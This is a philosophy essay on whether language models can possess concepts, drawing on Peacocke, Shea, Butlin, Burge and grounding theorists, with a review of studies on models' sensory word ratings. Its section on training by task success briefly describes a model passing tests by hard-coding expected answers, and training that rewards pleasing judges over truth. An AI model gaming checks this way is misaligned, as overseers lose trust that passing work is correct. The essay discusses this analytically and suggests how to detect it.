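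McDowell also suggested that the experience contains a short-lived ability to recognise the exact shade or shape again. Peacocke replies, following the philosopher Diana Raffman, that people can distinguish far more shades than they can remember. He adds that even if memory were as sharp as sight, a person would still see a definite shade the first time she came across it, when there was nothing to recognise.

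### Whether such experiences can give reasons

McDowell's main objection is about justification. He holds that a thinker must be able to examine the relation between her experience and her judgement, and to say what her reasons are. He doubts that she can compare the two if the experience has no conceptual content. He thinks that anyone who lets such an experience justify a belief accepts what Wilfrid Sellars called the *Myth of the Given*, the idea that something non-conceptual can support what we think. Hutto reports in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* that McDowell made the same charge against Evans, who held that information from the senses becomes conceptual only when a person makes a judgement.

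Peacocke answers that we can use concepts to think about something nonconceptual. The woman in the bathroom can say, "I believe it's square because it looks that way." Her phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but it refers to a way of perceiving a shape, which need not be conceptual. She can then ask whether looking that way is a good reason to call something square. In asking this, she examines the relation between her experience and her judgement, as McDowell required.

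This shows that people can reflect on nonconceptual experience, but not why the experience is a *good* reason. To explain that, Peacocke compares perception with logic, where a valid inference preserves truth whether or not the thinker can say why. Similarly, if the tile has the shape it appears to have, it must be square. The woman only has to respond to this connection and can leave the proof to philosophers.

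Castellano thinks that Peacocke falls for the Myth of the Given anyway. He argues that a perceiver cannot tell from scenario content that the conditions for applying a concept hold. A perceiver could tell this from protopropositions, but according to Castellano, that is only because Peacocke gives them the powers of conceptual thought while denying that they are conceptual.

Peacocke's answer to this is better than a mere change of label, because he says what else a thinker needs to have a concept. A creature might be able to accept that three posts are in a straight line only by looking at them, remembering what it saw, or using its mental map of the area. A child who lays a ruler along the posts because she cannot tell by looking has grasped something more. She treats their straightness as something there to be discovered in any number of ways, which Peacocke thinks is part of conceiving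 of the world as objective. Seeing keeps a special place among her grounds for applying the concept, but it is not her only ground. Perceptual content can therefore be structured like a sentence without being conceptual, because the perceiver may have no other way of finding out the same thing.

### Whether the perceiver must be conscious

Peacocke says that the ways we perceive things are "at the conscious, personal level". They contribute to what an experience is like, and he thinks that, as features of subjective experience, they can entitle a person to a judgement. Ivanov (2016), in *Observational Concepts and Experience*, calls a view of this kind *concept experientialism* and treats a *tracking view* of concepts as a challenge to it. As the name suggests, on a tracking view, grasping a concept would require only a state that reliably follows the relevant property.

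It is unclear whether Peacocke's argument depends on the experience being conscious, because he also assumes that it can be correct or incorrect, that it is finely detailed, and that the thinker can use it or decline to trust it. One can imagine a man who has no visual experience but whose brain still processes light. Detailed and accurate beliefs about the colours in front of him simply occur to him, and he withholds them when he learns that the lamps are red. His beliefs seem reasonable. But if he regained his sight, he could be surprised to discover that *this* colour, which he now sees, is the one his beliefs had been about. By Peacocke's test, then, the man's old and new concepts would be different, even though both refer to red.

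This suggests the two versions of the condition may describe two different concepts. If experience is part of a sighted person's concept of red, a machine without consciousness could not have that concept. It could still have a concept that refers to the same colour, as long as a perceptual state of the right kind guided its judgements.

A robot with a camera that measures depth has something close in form to a scenario, since it stores the position and colour of surfaces around its own body. Whether this could be perceptual content may depend on which of Peacocke's views we accept. According to Hutto, Peacocke at first denied that a creature with no concepts could have scenario content. On that view, what the robot stores would not be scenario content until the robot had some concepts. In 2001 Peacocke allowed that creatures with few concepts or none could share some of the content of our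 perception. A robot might then have perceptual content before it acquired any concepts.

The tile provides a more exacting test, because people can see it as a square or as a regular diamond without its moving. A program that labels every tilted square "diamond" has learned only about tilt. To meet even the undemanding version of Peacocke's condition, a vision system should sometimes register the symmetry about the sides and sometimes the symmetry about the angles, and judge "square" or "regular diamond" accordingly. If an engineer changed which symmetry the system registered without changing the picture, its judgement should change too.

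### What text contains about colour

A model that receives only text fails both versions, because none of its states responds to the colour of a tomato in front of it. It might still learn a lot about how colours are related. Suppose people judge red and orange to be 2 steps apart, orange and green 6, and red and green 9, and the distances between a model's internal states for the same pairs of words are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The order of the pairs from closest to furthest apart is the same in both cases, so the model has recovered part of the structure of colour from the way people write about it.

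Nicholas Shea raises the possibility that a language model learns the similarity space of the colours, citing Anders Søgaard's 2023 paper *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus*. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a related 2022 result in which Patel and Pavlick showed that models trained only on text could generalise concepts of spatial direction, such as "left" and "right".

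Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared how words are arranged in 20 language models and in models of Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They learned a mapping between the two from 16,000 words and tested it on another 4,000. For the best model, the mapping placed more than 60 per cent of the new words among the 50 nearest to the right one, where chance would give about 1 per cent. Larger models generally did better. The result shows that models organise facts as people do, but because Wikidata is made of symbols, it does not show that they represent how anything looks.

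Even a perfect copy of the distances between colours would not establish which colour is which. If we arranged the hues evenly in a circle and swapped each with its opposite, red and green would change places but every distance would stay the same. Text provides other clues, such as that tomatoes and blood are red. These clues fix which word belongs at which point on the circle, but they do not enable the model to tell by looking that something has the colour at that point.

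### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

The largest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers much more than colour. It uses about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Seven of the ratings concerned features such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. Six concerned how much people experience it through each of the senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and five how much they experience it by moving a part of the body. The researchers gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

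They then asked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. With four models, there were 28 comparisons for the seven general features, 24 for the senses and 20 for the movements.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| General, such as pleasantness | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

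GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also compared whole sets of ratings, because single ones can mislead. For example, people rate both pasta and roses as strongly connected with smell, but pasta is much more like noodles than like roses. The researchers measured how far apart every pair of words was on all the ratings of one kind, and the models again matched people best on the general features. The GPT models clearly did worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move, or that concepts of action may depend more on having a body.

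Most of these ratings come from 2023 models, which developers have since replaced. Xu and colleagues report that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performs much like GPT-4 and still has trouble with finer sensory and motor features.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people's ratings connect most closely with vision. The strength of a feature's connection with vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across features, but only 26 per cent in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. The models also differed in many other ways, so we cannot attribute all the improvement to images. For example, GPT-4 also improved on taste, even though pictures contain no flavours and people's ratings hardly connect taste with vision. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people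 on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below their agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below.

Later work suggests that training on images helps, but only modestly. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tested which properties of objects, such as a rose's color or sweet smell, can be read from a model's internal states. Image models whose training also included another kind of data, such as text, did slightly better than models trained on language alone. Models trained only on images did about as well as the language models, even on what an object is for. An object's purpose isn't directly visible, so the image models must have relied on correlations between appearance and use. A language model may likewise have learned that flowers are associated with sweet smells without representing a smell.

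Two other papers address weaknesses in this kind of evidence. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* argues that a model's weak sensory representations do not rule out better ones, and tests whether sensory cues in the prompt help a text-only model reason about a caption as if it were an image. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) returns to much simpler word representations, calculated only from which words occur together, and uses them to predict people's sensory ratings for words held back from training. A successful prediction would therefore have to come from text, not images.

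None of these studies tests Peacocke's condition, which requires judgements based on perception, because the ratings measure knowledge about perception. Xu and colleagues first asked the GPT models how much they experienced things through the senses and got the reply that the models had no body. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience things that way. Someone who lost her sense of smell years ago could answer that question perfectly, but a smoke detector could not, even though it detects smoke.

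### Colour without sight

Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts and responded to them much as sighted people do. They take this as evidence that a learner can form a rich concept from language without the relevant sense.

Unlike a text-only model, however, blind people can touch and hear things, and they know how it feels to be warm or hungry. Xu and colleagues note that what people learn through touch and the inner senses is related to what they learn through sight, so these senses may make up for some of the missing information. Blind people also manage with far less language. By one estimate quoted in the study, GPT-3 learned from text that would take a person 20,000 years to read. A more informative experiment would ask blind people and text-only models to make the same ratings of vision and movement. If the models' trouble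 with movement comes from having no body, blind people should not share it. If it comes from gaps in what people write, better descriptions of movement should help the models.

Peacocke can accept that a blind woman can think about red. The geometer's concept of a circle does not depend on how circles look, and she may similarly have a concept of red that relies on what she has learned about light, surfaces and other people's reactions, or one that she has through sharing the word with sighted people. On his account, she lacks the observational concept. Her answers resemble a sighted person's, which is evidence that the two concepts support many of the same inferences, but not that they are the same concept.

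### Concepts as a connection between systems

Shea connects concepts with perception more loosely than Peacocke does. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), he asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but people can work out what it does with its claws and whether its gown flaps in the wind. He explains this as two kinds of process working together. General reasoning can combine *crab* and *skiing* freely, as a sentence combines words, but by itself it contains little information about snow or claws. Special-purpose systems simulate movements, plan routes, estimate how good an outcome would be and predict how other people will feel. They do this very well, but only where their built-in assumptions hold. A concept connects the two kinds of process, because it is a component of reasoning and using it gives the thinker access to what the special-purpose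 systems have stored.

Sarah Fisher, one of the book's commentators, pointed out that language models seem to lack many of these systems. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current models therefore cannot think by simulation as people do, but he is not sure that they have no special-purpose systems. He asks whether a language model that has learned the similarity space of the colours has a special-purpose representation in which it could run simulations. If so, even a model trained on text might have some capacity for sensory representation. He leaves the question open, partly because researchers are only beginning to understand what happens inside these networks.

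He also does not think that having concepts requires such systems. In his view, "concept" is a theoretical term that we can define more or less broadly, as long as we say what our definition explains. If a concept is only a component that a thinker can combine freely with others, then young children, computer systems and perhaps some animals have concepts. Having concepts in this sense would not be enough for the powerful kind of thinking he describes in people, which also needs working memory, control of attention and a shared space where the different systems' contributions come together.

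On Shea's account, a learned colour space should count as a special-purpose system only if the model uses it to work things out. Suppose researchers moved *orange* close to *blue* in a model's colour space. If the model uses the space in this way, it should then give different answers about which paints to mix, which scarf goes with a blue coat and which colour lies between red and yellow, but still answer that oranges grow on trees. If only one of the colour answers changed, the arrangement would probably be a by-product of which words occur together.

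Peacocke would want the space to be connected with things the model perceives. Shea notes that developers can give language models pictures or video and connect them to robots. A green tomato is a better test of such a system than a red one, because a model that relies on what people usually write about tomatoes might call the green one red. A model with an observational concept should judge that it is green, and should become less sure if it learns there is a green lamp overhead.

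## Getting reference from function and from shared language

A model that receives only text may lack the observational concept *red* but still share some of our concepts in less demanding ways. Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it must carry information about for the system to perform its function. Others hold that people can think about things they barely understand because they share a language with people who understand them better. On either view, a machine that has never seen or felt a rash could have states about rashes.

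### Functions and mistakes

The example of the frog that snaps at bees as well as flies showed that a theory of content needs a standard of correctness, not just causes. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan found this standard in biological function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Similarly, if frogs inherited the brain state that makes them snap because it helped their ancestors catch flies, its function is to indicate flies, and it misrepresents a bee as a fly when a bee sets it off.

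Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies this idea to learning as well as evolution. He calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and if a suitable history explains why it does so. That history may be natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design.

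His toy example is a vehicle that moves along a line. A register *r* tracks its position, and another state *t* sets a target. The motor responds to the difference *t* − *r*, and the vehicle stops when this reaches zero. Suppose *t* changes at random until the vehicle happens to stop at a charging point 10 metres along, which fixes *t* at 10. Reaching the charger is now a function the vehicle has learned. We can explain how it succeeds by saying that *r* represents its position. If a fault makes *r* read 2 metres too low, the vehicle stops at 12 metres, and we can explain the failure by saying that *r* misrepresents its position.

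Feedback can create a function even when the outcome does not benefit the learner. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, although the habit puts it at an evolutionary disadvantage. Design also creates functions, but Shea does not use designed functions to explain where content ultimately comes from, because they depend on what the designer already thinks. He limits his theory to states simpler than beliefs. On his theory, a state could therefore represent something without being part of a thought.

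### A chatbot that diagnoses rashes

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used functions to distinguish two kinds of program. One was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to continue text. The other was a medical chatbot of the kind that Babylon Health appeared to be planning. Butlin asked whether either could have the concepts needed to understand "I have a rash".

On his account, a system has the concept *skin* if it can use representations that are about skin and can recombine them roughly as Evans required. The parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is supposed to do, so we can work out what the system probably represents by asking what information it needs for its job.

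A medical chatbot's job is to diagnose a user and recommend what to do. Butlin argued that it would most likely do this by building up a record of the user's condition, for example that she has a red patch on her calf and lives in the tropics, and combining it with medical knowledge. The diagnosis will tend to be right if the record is accurate and wrong if it is not. The record is therefore about the user's skin, even though the chatbot receives only text.

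GPT-3's function was to produce likely continuations of text, so it needed information only about words and what tends to follow them. It answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one trivia test correctly without helpful context. But Butlin thought that if it could answer that Richard I was king of England before John, this might be because it represented sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common. He preferred this explanation because such a model would probably repeat common misconceptions. That is weak evidence, since people repeat misconceptions too. A stronger reason is that GPT-3's training rewarded common falsehoods just as much as common truths.

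Butlin held that using GPT-3 to answer medical questions would not change what its states represent, because only proper functions determine content. He defined an artefact's *proper function* as the performance that its makers intended and that shaped it, and an *expedient function* as a use somebody finds for it later. For example, propping a door open with a chair gives the chair only an expedient function.

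He then argued that a chatbot's representations could be systematic. It would need to represent swelling in both an ankle and an abdomen and apply the same knowledge to each, so it would benefit from representations with reusable parts. If a user mentioned a rash, it might hypothesize that she has shingles and choose questions to test this. It would then be representing something nobody had mentioned, which Camp's higher grade of systematicity requires.

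This part of the argument shows which representations would be useful to a good medical chatbot, but not that any actual chatbot has them. A program might reach many correct diagnoses by matching phrases to recommendations, without representing any patient's leg. A system's function gives us a reason to look for certain representations inside it, but we have to examine the system to find out whether it has them.

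### Arthritis in the thigh

Even if the chatbot has some concept of rashes, its concept might differ from the one people have. Butlin's answer relies on social externalism, which Tyler Burge defended in 1979 with the example of a patient who misunderstands arthritis. The patient, whom Verdejo (2018) calls Bert in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but he is willing to accept correction from people who know better.

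Burge then imagined Bert growing up with the same body and experiences in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for the ailment in his thigh. His word would stand for a different condition, which philosophers call tharthritis, and his belief could be true. Since nothing inside Bert differs between the two cases, Burge concluded that what Bert thinks depends partly on his community.

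This is awkward for Peacocke, who distinguishes concepts by what a thinker must do to possess them. Bert apparently does not know what it is for something to be arthritis. In *A Study of Concepts*, Peacocke therefore separated a concept's possession condition from its *attribution conditions*, the conditions under which a report such as "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" is true. Someone who does not call a certain dark shade "red" when he sees it in normal light fails the possession condition for *red*. We may still truly say that he believes something is red, because he defers to other people about the word. On this view, Bert does not fully possess the concept *arthritis*, but we can correctly say that he has beliefs about arthritis.

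Verdejo objects that Burge meant such reports to describe Bert's state of mind, not just his relation to a word. Neither Burge nor Peacocke explains how someone could have a belief about arthritis without possessing the concept. Requiring full mastery would also imply that people lack concepts they seem to have. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, believed that atoms are indivisible. If this mistake means that he lacked the concept *atom*, physicists who say that atoms can be split are not disagreeing with him.

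Concepts of natural kinds raise a related problem. Many people do not know that sponges are animals, but it would be odd to say they lack the concept *animal*. Peacocke's account allows for this ignorance because it requires only that a thinker take the concept to cover whatever is of the same underlying kind as familiar examples. Verdejo replies that this requirement is too easy to meet. A student who has seen a few drawings of frogs and heard that they are amphibians would meet it for *amphibian* while knowing almost nothing about amphibians. He adds that Peacocke's later work seems to accept that people can possess concepts they only partly understand.

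If Peacocke's distinction is sound, the report "The chatbot believes that the user has arthritis" could be true even if the chatbot does not fully possess the concept of arthritis. But such a report is true only of something that has beliefs. Bert's deference determines which disease his belief is about, and nobody doubts that he has beliefs.

### Three ways to share a concept

Philosophers have offered different explanations of how a shared word gives people a shared concept. Butlin argued that each would apply to chatbots as well as to people.

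The oldest explanation is deference, in which experts' knowledge determines what a concept refers to, and other people share the concept because they are ready to let experts correct them. Butlin thought the clearest requirement was a disposition to adjust one's use of a concept to match experts' use. Suppose a chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and a user says that somebody drew on her with a marker pen. The chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo, and she corrects it. If it then changes how it uses the word, Butlin would say that it has the concept *tattoo* through deference to people.

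Laura and François Schroeter explain how people share a concept by how they connect a word with their own thoughts. Someone who first hears of an architectural genre called "prairie style" acquires a concept that is automatically about whatever the phrase stands for, without having to work out that the two refer to the same thing. Her concept joins a tradition that includes other people's uses of the phrase. A chatbot that treats its own representation of shingles as linked in this way to the word "shingles" would join the corresponding tradition.

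Fodor and Millikan emphasise tracking. If someone learns that curlews are nearby only because a friend mentions hearing them, the friend's remarks connect her thoughts to curlews, much as an instrument might. Similarly, a chatbot could have an internal symbol that becomes active when users say they have a headache. Since such reports are usually true, the symbol would track headaches reasonably well.

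But the symbol would correlate even better with *reports* of headaches. Butlin needs the chatbot's function to settle whether the symbol represents headaches or reports of them. Recommending treatment requires information about the headache, and the report matters only as evidence of it. We could test this with a user who writes that she has no headache but complains of a tight band around her forehead. If the symbol represents headaches, it should become active here too and affect which questions the chatbot asks next.

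### Mary and Helen Keller

The chatbot would have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but would never have had one. Some philosophers think there are *phenomenal concepts*, which only someone who has had the right conscious experience can possess. Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary knows all about colour science but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen red, so she lacks the concept *red* if it is a phenomenal concept.

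Butlin follows Derek Ball, who argues from social externalism that there are no phenomenal concepts. The English word "red" expresses a concept, and Mary can acquire it as Bert acquired the concept of arthritis, by sharing the word with other people. A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that "red" expresses two concepts and that Mary has only one of them. But suppose Mary, still in her room, and a woman outside both say that seeing red is a conscious experience. The defender must say that they have expressed different thoughts, that the woman outside uses one word for two concepts, or that the woman outside lacks the phenomenal concept too. Butlin finds none of these options attractive.

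He dismisses the idea of two concepts for one word too quickly. Like the imaginary man who regains his sight, Mary could be surprised by which colour she sees when she leaves her room, so by Peacocke's test she would gain a second concept. Butlin's alternative answer is better because it does not require Ball to be right. Whichever concept Mary has in her room is enough for her to understand "Rashes are typically red."

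He also gives real examples. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, learned to read and write English, earned a degree and became an author. Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, can certainly understand "Smith kicked the winning penalty." These examples show that a person can understand a word without the sense or limb most closely connected with it. But Keller could feel a rash on her arm, and Clark can move other parts of his body. Butlin admits that a chatbot's understanding would differ from ours more than theirs does, but sees no reason why such differences should rule out understanding in general.

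People can also misunderstand each other even when they are thinking of the same thing. In Brian Loar's example, two people are watching a man on television and do not realise that he is the man they see on the train each morning. One says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television, and the other thinks this is about the man on the train. Butlin doubts that chatbots would be especially prone to such mistakes. Following Simon Prosser, he points out that a listener needs to interpret "he", but can normally assume that "beech tree" means the same to both speakers.

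### The vector grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. Someone who knew no language and tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would only go from one meaningless string to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the lists of numbers inside a language model. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

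| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of *dog* |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation of dogs with actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A representation of dogs with sights, sounds or movements that involve dogs |
| Relational | The word "dog" with words such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of "dog" with another's, so that they understand each other |
| Epistemic | The word "dog" with a stored body of facts about dogs |

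They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect representations only to other representations, which must still be connected to things in the world, such as dogs. Even a link to a camera image does not help unless the image represents a dog. Logical words may be an exception, because the inferences people make with "and" may be all there is to its meaning.

For referential grounding, a state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, and the system must use that information. The state must also have the *function* of carrying it, as a result of selection or learning, so that the state can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the causal requirement. The connection can be indirect, since most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium and can still think about it. It is harder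 to show that a model trained on text can acquire functions that concern anything other than text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière find such functions mainly in what developers do after pretraining. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one, and training makes the chosen answers more probable. This training favours internal states that track the facts, so those states acquire the function of tracking them. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who thinks that a model's outputs are meaningful because they depend on an existing language, finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could make the difference between being about something and not. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this difference has little to do with how impressive a system is, since many simple organisms have states that are about things.

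A more serious difficulty is that judges choose what they *believe* to be true. If they share a misconception, training favours states that agree with it. On Shea's account, learning creates a function only for the outcome that feedback directly reinforces. When a monkey reaches for a grape, that outcome is getting the grape, not moving its arm. In this training, the outcome might be the judges' approval, and truth might matter only as a way of getting that approval. Defenders can reply that the judges' choices depended on the facts often enough for the facts to explain why the model succeeded. This reply is convincing for subjects on which the judges checked their answers.

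Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone is sometimes enough. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to continue written records of the board game Othello. In 2023 they found that it represented whether each square was empty, held its own piece or held its opponent's. When they changed an opponent's piece to the network's own in this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So even a model trained only to continue sequences can represent what the sequences describe, if this helps it to continue them. This weakens Butlin's case against GPT-3. But Othello has a few strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect ordinary text to have the same effect only in limited areas.

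Suppose one model goes through pretraining and then learns from the judges' choices, while another has only pretraining but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. The two would answer every question the same way, but because Coelho Mollo and Millière's account emphasizes history, states that got their meaning from the judges' choices in the first model would have no such meaning in the second. Evans would probably have objected, since he doubted that a difference in history alone could change what Sam was thinking about when he remembered a steel ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this difference more easily because they claim only that a model's states are about things, not that the model thinks or understands.

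### Training on task success

Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots does not fit present systems well, because developers build chatbots by further training language models. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) instead distinguish models by their training. They argue that the outputs of a model with only pretraining do not have the function of describing anything, but that those of a model trained further for correctness may.

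Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, a model may receive a faulty program, search through its files, run it, and edit it until it passes tests. By Butlin's criterion, this gives the model a function that concerns more than language, because an edit that looks like a programmer's work is not rewarded if the program still fails. A model that can repair many different faults and recover from its own failed attempts also robustly produces programs that pass the tests, as Shea's definition requires. Such a model falls in the same category as the chatbot under Butlin's criterion. But its new function concerns programs and files, which does not show that the model represents skin.

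Suppose developers also train a model on thousands of written descriptions of skin complaints, each with a recorded diagnosis. They intend it to diagnose disease correctly, and this intention shapes the training, so diagnosing disease is one of the model's proper functions by Butlin's definition. On Shea's account, a function that comes from the developers' intention cannot be the original source of content, so we must ask what the feedback reinforced. If laboratory tests settled each recorded diagnosis, matching it generally depends on the state of the patient's skin. But if doctors used the phrase "urgent referral" only in descriptions of cancer, the model could have succeeded by detecting the phrase, and its state might represent only that phrase. Butlin's criterion is therefore easier to meet than Shea's.

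Programming tasks have the same weakness. If the tests cover only three inputs, a model can pass them by writing a program that stores the three answers. Training reinforces passing the tests, whether or not the program works, much as the rat's training reinforced pressing a lever that did it no good. To find out what the model represents, researchers could give it pairs of programs that pass the same tests, where only one program in each pair works, and check whether its internal states distinguish them.

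Access to tools does not by itself give a model new functions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2, by contrast, is a model that could already handle pictures and text before it was trained to turn them into a robot's movements. This training favours states that carry information about objects the robot has to handle. Connecting a trained model to a patient's thermometer gives it new information, but its states acquire no new function until further training rewards it for using the readings well.

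Butlin's criterion may be easier to meet here too. Suppose a company builds a medical service by writing instructions for an existing model and connecting it to patients' records. The company's purpose shaped the service, though not the model's weights, so the service as a whole would have the proper function of helping to diagnose patients. Its stored notes could then be about patients' symptoms even if no state of the model had acquired such a function.

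### What deference requires

When Bert defers to a doctor, he already has a mind and wants to use "arthritis" correctly. For deference, Butlin requires only a disposition to follow expert usage, which may be too little. A pharmacy's label printer that downloads a corrected list of disease names every night has such a disposition, but it has no concept of arthritis. Butlin can answer that the printer fails his other requirements, because it has no representations of diseases that it can recombine. On this answer, deference determines which concept a system has only if the system already has representations of the right sort. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, considers it plausible that the thinker must also understand the word slightly, for instance by knowing its grammatical category and roughly what kind of thing it refers to.

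Requiring an explicit intention to accept correction would be too strict. Young children constantly follow adults' use of words, and many of them could not say what an expert is. But a tendency to change one's usage is not enough either, because a chatbot might adopt the last usage it was given. A chatbot that agrees with a user that "arthritis" means any disease of the eye has moved away from the experts' usage.

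A reasonable requirement between these two is that the system must treat a correction as showing that it had applied the concept wrongly. If a doctor tells Bert that arthritis occurs only in joints, he should give up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, and any similar belief about his uncle's thigh, but still believe that his thigh hurts. If the doctor says only that a scan found no arthritis in his knee, he should give up just the belief that he has it there. A chatbot that distinguished such cases, and gave more weight to a medical body's definition than to a stranger's, would be deferring in much the way Bert does. It could do so without explicitly intending to. But if its weights stay the same, it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation, as a person with amnesia might.

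Greenberg doubts that deference can explain how people think with concepts they only partly understand. On most theories, having a concept means being disposed to apply it, or draw inferences with it, in the right way. Deference does not guarantee this disposition, since Bert defers to doctors and still applies *arthritis* wrongly. If deference is instead a separate way of having a concept, we need to know what Bert and his doctor have in common that allows them both to think about arthritis.

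People also seem able to have a concept they only partly understand without deferring to anyone about it. Newton thought about mathematical limits when arguably nobody fully grasped the concept, although Peacocke would credit him with an implicit conception of it. Someone may forget much of what she learned about a concept at school and not realise it. In one of Burge's examples, a man who knows how people use the word "sofa" comes to believe that sofas are really religious objects. He won't defer to them about sofas, because he thinks they are wrong.

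Greenberg therefore suggests that to have a concept is to be *responsible* to the standard that goes with it, whether or not one is disposed to meet that standard. What could make a machine responsible in this way? Butlin and Viebahn argue that even models trained for correctness cannot make assertions, because the people they deal with cannot sanction them. For concepts, however, the possibility of sanctions cannot be what makes a thinker responsible, since Newton's thoughts about limits could be wrong before anybody was able to correct them. A machine's training might make it responsible instead. If laboratory results determined which of a model's diagnoses were rewarded in training, a later diagnosis of skin cancer can be a mistake by that standard, even if no doctor ever checks it.
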